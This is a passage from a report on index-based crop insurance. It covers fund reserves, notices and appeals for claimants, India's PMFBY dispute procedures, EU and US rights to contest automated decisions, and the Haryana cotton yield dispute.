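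The average annual shortfall in payments, E, was 7.1% of the maximum payout, and the shortfall in a one-in-twenty bad year, V, was 26.8%. The cost of keeping capital available, r, was 8%. These figures gave a contribution of a little under 9% of the maximum payout. Adding it to the index premium raised the total from 12.9% to 21.5%, an increase of two-thirds. The index did not fail everywhere in the same year, so a shared fund needed less than separate village funds, which would have required about 10%.

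Contributions alone would not have been enough at the start. The fund needed initial capital equal to 19.7% of the maximum payout, and further injections of 13.7% in 1983 and 1984. A new fund can easily run out of money if its first few seasons are bad.

Farmers' memory errors may have inflated these figures, but the figures also leave out moral hazard. The farmers had no payment at stake when they ranked past years. If a fund paid whenever a village reported a bad season, every village would have a reason to report one. The fund would therefore need audits or similar evidence, which the estimated contribution does not cover.

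The contract should also state what happens if approved claims exceed the money available. Paying every claimant the same fraction of their claim would be fairer than paying claims in the order they arrive, which would favour people with phones and good connections.

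## Giving claimants notice, reasons and an appeal

Audits and reserve funds correct some errors, but a claimant whose loss still goes unpaid needs a way to challenge the result. In indemnity insurance, the claimant can dispute the insurer's estimate of the loss. Under a pure index contract, the loss has no legal bearing on the payment, so the claimant can dispute only the index reading. Suppose the gauge reads 101 mm under the drought contract from the first section, which starts to pay below 100 mm of rain. A farmer whose crop died would get nothing by proving the loss, but would get $100 by proving that the gauge read 6 mm too high.

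When a learned model estimates losses, the contract's wording affects whether a claimant can challenge the estimate. If the insurer promises to pay when the area's yield falls below a threshold, the model only measures that yield, and a claimant can argue that the measurement is wrong. If the contract defines the index as the model's output, that output is correct by definition unless somebody ran the model wrongly. PMFBY, India's national scheme, uses the first kind of wording, since its formula refers to the unit's actual yield.

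### Four grounds of challenge

| Ground | Example | Evidence needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong data about the claimant** | A bank registers a soybean grower under paddy | Policy receipt, land record, proof of sowing | Recalculate one person's payment |
| **Misapplied formula** | The insurer uses the wrong threshold yield | Every number in the formula | Recalculate for everyone affected |
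| **Model wrong for the area** | The model estimates 950 kg per hectare where fields averaged 750 kg | Crop cuts on random plots | Correct the yield for the whole unit |
| **Loss outside the index** | One field floods while the neighbours harvest normally | Photographs or an inspection | Pay by a second route, if the contract has one |

Mistakes in a claimant's details are the easiest to fix. They are also common in India, where banks enrol many farmers who take crop loans. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Implementation of PMFBY in Odisha* (2025), an answer to parliament, lists incorrect or late applications from banks among the main causes of complaints about payment. If an insurer rejects a borrower's application because of an error the bank didn't correct, the bank has to pay any claim itself. To catch such errors earlier, Rajasthan now requires insurers to check crop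 and land records before they approve a policy, according to Rural Voice's *Crop Insurance Policies to Be Approved Only After Verification from Kharif 2026*.

A model error that affects a whole area is much harder to prove. One farmer's harvest of 400 kg is consistent with a village average of 950 kg, so evidence from the farmer's own field doesn't show that the model is wrong. The best evidence is the standing crop, which is gone after harvest. Very few claimants could supply a measurement of the whole area, so an appeal on this ground has to trigger one. If the crop is gone, the reviewers can look at crop cuts made for other purposes, or at how much grain reached local markets, but this is weaker evidence.

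An appeal about a loss outside the index should usually fail, unless the contract has an audit clause or similar provision. The scheme should still record these refusals. If hundreds of farmers report the same uncovered problem, such as locusts or empty pods, the buyer needs to know before renewing the contract.

### What the notice should contain

A farmer can't appeal on any of these grounds without knowing how the insurer reached the payment. Suppose the threshold yield is 999 kg, the model estimates 950 kg and the sum insured is Rs 42,000 per hectare. The notice should give those three numbers, the resulting payment of Rs 2,060 per hectare, and the insurance unit, crop and area on record. Anyone with a calculator could then use the formula to check the payment. The notice should also give the deadline for an appeal and the name of the office that accepts them.

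People who receive nothing need this notice most, and they are the easiest to forget, because no transfer arrives to prompt a question.

Explaining the 950 kg estimate is harder, because a neural network doesn't produce a short list of reasons. The insurer can still give the estimates for neighbouring units, the model's typical error for that crop, and the payout a different estimate would have led to. In this example, the payout at 750 kg would have been Rs 10,468. A farmer who knows that the village harvested about 750 kg can then see how much money is at stake and which number to dispute.

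### Who may object in India

The Ministry of Agriculture & Farmers Welfare's 2023 guidelines for PMFBY set out separate procedures for yield disputes and grievances. The guidelines remain in use for 2026–27 because the government has not finished approving the scheme's next cycle, according to a notice from the Himachal Pradesh Department of Agriculture (2026).

Yield disputes are between the state government and the insurer. The steps are as follows:

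1. The insurer has seven days from receiving the yield data to report a specific anomaly. After that, the guidelines treat the data as accepted.
2. The head of the state department in charge has another seven days to resolve it.
3. Either side can then appeal to a state technical committee, which must give a reasoned decision.
4. A central technical committee can hear a further appeal, and may ask a government agency for an analysis within a month.

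The last step applies only if the state's and the insurer's yield estimates differ by more than 25%, documents show faulty fieldwork in at least 20% of the district's units or planned surveys for that crop, and the insurer has supported its objection with satellite, weather or model data. The 25% threshold is high, because accepting a yield 24% above the true 750 kg would cut the payment in the example from Rs 10,468 to about Rs 2,900.

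Farmers have no role in this sequence. The insurer can watch the crop cuts and receives the results, but it has a financial reason to object only when a yield looks too low, and it gains by staying silent when one looks too high. The state might object on the farmers' behalf, but some states also have a financial reason to accept a high estimate. Their contracts return part of the premium subsidy to the treasury when claims are low, as the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Crop Insurance Payouts in Haryana* (2025) explains.

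The technical analysis has its own bias. The agency sorts units into four or five classes, from very good to very poor, once by measured yield and once by a proxy such as satellite greenness. If the two results are more than two classes apart, it can treat the measured yield as an outlier and blend it with a modelled one, giving more weight to the figure with the smaller error. This is a sensible way to catch invented crop cuts, but a green soybean field with empty pods produces the same mismatch. Suppose honest crop cuts find 400 kg with a typical error of 100 kg, and the model estimates 1,000 kg with a typical error of 200 kg. The blended yield would be 600 kg, which would cut a correct payment by a third, from about Rs 25,200 to Rs 16,800.

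The state's mentor agency for yield models also sits on the state committee, so it may have to judge results it helped approve.

A farmer can file a grievance by phone, app or handwritten letter. The local grievance officer has seven days to act. An appeal goes to a district committee, which includes farmers' representatives and the insurer and has 15 days to act. A further appeal goes to a state committee. Cases can go straight to the state committee if they affect many districts, involve a breach of the guidelines or exceed Rs 2.5 million. At Rs 10,468 per hectare, one farmer would need about 240 hectares to reach that sum, but 120 farmers with two hectares each could reach it together.

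The deadlines look generous to farmers on paper, but in 2021 a parliamentary committee was "surprised and disappointed" to find no data on the complaints that these committees had resolved, according to Down To Earth's *Panel ‘disappointed’ about no data on complaints resolved under PMFBY*. The government told parliament in 2025 that yield disputes between states and insurers had fallen significantly as technology spread (Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Disputes Between Farmers and Insurance Companies Regarding Claim Realizations* (2025)). The fall, if real, is poor evidence that farmers are receiving the right amounts, because insurers have less to dispute when a model's errors are in their favour.

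### Rights in European and American law

The broadest legal right to challenge an automated decision is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human review, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

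Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a technology company that estimates individual farmers' losses could be making the decision, even though the insurer pays the claim.

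The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone operator refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

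These rights would almost certainly cover a model that assesses a European farmer's own photographs. It is less clear whether they cover an area index. A district's average yield is not data about any one person, but the insurer combines it with a farmer's records to calculate the payment. Both rulings concerned scores for individuals, so they don't settle the question. The law protects only natural persons, so governments that buy disaster cover, as Malawi and Jamaica did, have no rights under it. Indian farmers insured by an Indian scheme are normally outside it too, and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent of Article 22.

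The EU's AI Act covers even less of this field. Its list of high-risk systems includes those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in crop, property or disaster insurance. It also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential public assistance. A model that a state uses to decide who receives disaster relief could therefore count as high-risk, but the same model used in a private policy would not. People affected by a decision based on a listed system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk requirements to December 2027.

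In the United States, the clearest requirements for human review concern health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool used in these decisions must take into account the patient's own history, not just data about a group. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making such refusals, and an Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually.

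An area index could not meet California's rule, because it is designed to settle individual claims with data about a group. None of the three laws applies to crop or hurricane insurance. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law that covers insurance among other decisions and offers an appeal, with human review where feasible. The state has postponed the law's original start date of February 2026. A model bulletin from the association of state insurance regulators covers more types of insurance and calls for written controls on AI, but it does not give claimants a right of appeal.

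For most crop and disaster schemes, then, claimants will have only the appeal that the contract or the scheme's own rules provide.

### What a high reversal rate can hide

Most of the evidence on how appeals turn out also comes from health insurance. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that private insurers in the US Medicare programme refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

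A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in 2023 concerns nH Predict, the company's algorithm for estimating how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, that more than 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed, and that the tool therefore has an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

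Even if both percentages are right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Suppose a scheme has 10,000 claimants and refuses 2,000 of them, 500 wrongly. Twenty of the 500 appeal, nobody else does, and 18 win. The reversal rate is 90%, although only 25% of the refusals were wrong, and 482 wrong refusals remain uncorrected.

The reversal rate can also change without any change in the model. If another 20 people appeal against correct refusals and lose, the rate drops to 45%, but the same 482 errors remain uncorrected. An insurer could lower the rate by encouraging hopeless appeals, or lower the number of reversals by making appeals tedious.

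A random sample avoids this problem. If reviewers check 200 of the 2,000 refusals at random, they should find about 50 errors, which matches the true rate of 25%. The US health department's inspector general similarly sampled 250 refusals of advance approval that Medicare insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coverage experts concluded that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. That error rate is serious, but far below 82%. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the years and methods differ and some appeals succeed when a doctor sends in missing documents.

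Appeals are likely to be an even poorer measure of missed losses in crop insurance than in health insurance. A patient usually has a doctor who knows that the insurer refused the treatment and can help contest the refusal, while many of Zambia's insured farmers did not know they were covered. Appeals can still reveal new kinds of error, such as a model's failure on one seed variety.

### Do appeals bring back delay and favouritism?

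Appeals can bring back the slow inspections and the arguments with well-connected claimants that an index was meant to avoid. After the 2022 monsoon season, farmers in the Sirsa district of Haryana waited for their payouts while officials handled an insurer's objections to the crop cuts. *Total Pending Amount of Compensation to the Farmers*, a paper from the state assembly, describes a district inquiry in January and February 2023, a meeting with the national government, two further committees and a referral to the state technical committee in May.

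Field measurement can also restore local influence over payouts. Business Standard reported in 2017 that claims in Gujarat reached 200% of premiums in the scheme's first year despite a good crop, and that insurers blamed faulty crop cutting. If a village can replace the model's estimate by requesting crop cuts, whoever controls the crop cuts controls the payment. Villages with confident leaders will request more of them, and successful appeals raise total claims, which everyone else helps pay for through higher premiums or taxes.

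These are good reasons to limit appeals, but weaker reasons to have none. In Sirsa, the insurer caused the delay, which would have happened even without farmers' appeals. The insurer can also avoid much of the harm from delay by paying the undisputed amount at once, such as the Rs 2,060 in the earlier example, so that the farmer waits only for the rest. Letting farmers keep that payment whatever the outcome of the appeal would make it safer for them to complain, though it would cost the insurer money when the first estimate was too high.

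Favouritism also occurs without formal appeals. India's agriculture minister told officials to go through all pending claims after complaints about payments of Re 1, according to Outlook Money's *Government Orders Probe Into Re 1 Crop Damage Claims; Shivraj Slams Insurers*. Farmers whose complaints never reach the news can't count on such a review. Working out a review procedure during an emergency, as Malawi had to, also takes months.

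A formal process can restrict the evidence in ways a minister's office can't. If the appeal begins before harvest, the reviewers can choose plots at random, keep the locations secret and send field staff from another district. They can also publish the measurements with their decision. A powerful landowner might still get a review, but would then find it hard to influence the result.

### Correcting a whole area

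When a model is wrong for an area, it makes the same error for everyone insured there, so hearing their appeals one at a time wastes effort. Suppose the 500 wrongly refused claimants in the earlier example live in ten units of 50 people each, and the 18 successful appellants come from eight of those units. Correcting only the successful appellants' claims would leave 482 errors, while applying each correction to the whole unit would pay 400 people and leave 100 errors.

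After the 2023 monsoon season, the insurer Kshema objected to the crop-cut yields for cotton in two districts of Haryana, Bhiwani and Charkhi Dadri. In August 2024, the state technical committee decided to use satellite-based estimates from government agencies instead. The agriculture ministry told parliament that the state and the insurer accepted the decision and did not appeal. The farmers, who stood to lose most, were not a party to the dispute.

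Farmers used India's right-to-information law to build their own case. According to farmers quoted by The Tribune, an official reply showed that 62,237 insured farmers in Bhiwani had claims worth Rs 3.1 billion based on the crop cuts, but only 25,527 had received any payment, totalling Rs 952 million. Farmers' organisations then asked the state grievance committee to review the technical committee's decision.

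In May 2026, the grievance committee ordered Kshema to settle the claims using the crop cuts. The Tribune's *Major relief for farmers* (2026) puts the extra payments at about Rs 2.55 billion, across 158 insurance units in Bhiwani and 135 in Charkhi Dadri. The committee found that field staff had followed the rules for crop cutting and Kshema had missed the deadlines for objections. When Kshema objected, it gave no reasons, and it later failed to support its case before a district committee. The grievance committee held that the scheme's rules allowed technology-based yields only for wheat and paddy, where they counted for 30%, and not for cotton.

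The order covered all the disputed units, so farmers did not each have to appeal. But the committee decided the case on procedure and never established which yields were more accurate. Kshema may have been right to suspect the crop cuts, even though it raised its objections late and badly, and the satellite estimates may have been accurate. The same disagreement could arise in a later cotton season, and the ruling would not help improve the model.

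The correction was also slow, coming more than two years after the harvest, and it depended partly on influence. One complainant credited a former state agriculture minister with getting the government to act. In early June 2026, a farmers' leader was still calling on the company to pay.

SabrangIndia reports that more than 200 farmers from 30 villages in Harda, in Madhya Pradesh, took their complaints to a district consumer forum after protests. Such a forum can rule that an insurer broke its contract, but it is poorly equipped to measure last season's harvest.

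A better procedure would let a village council, a farmers' group or a small number of claimants request a review for the whole unit. Reviewers would measure the yield or reanalyse the existing crop cuts, then apply the corrected figure to every policyholder in the unit, including those who never complained. If they found a fault in the model, such as a wrong growing period, the developer would correct it and rerun the model for every other unit that had the same fault. Publishing each unit's yield estimate, threshold and crop-cut results before payment would also save farmers the months it takes to get them through an information request.
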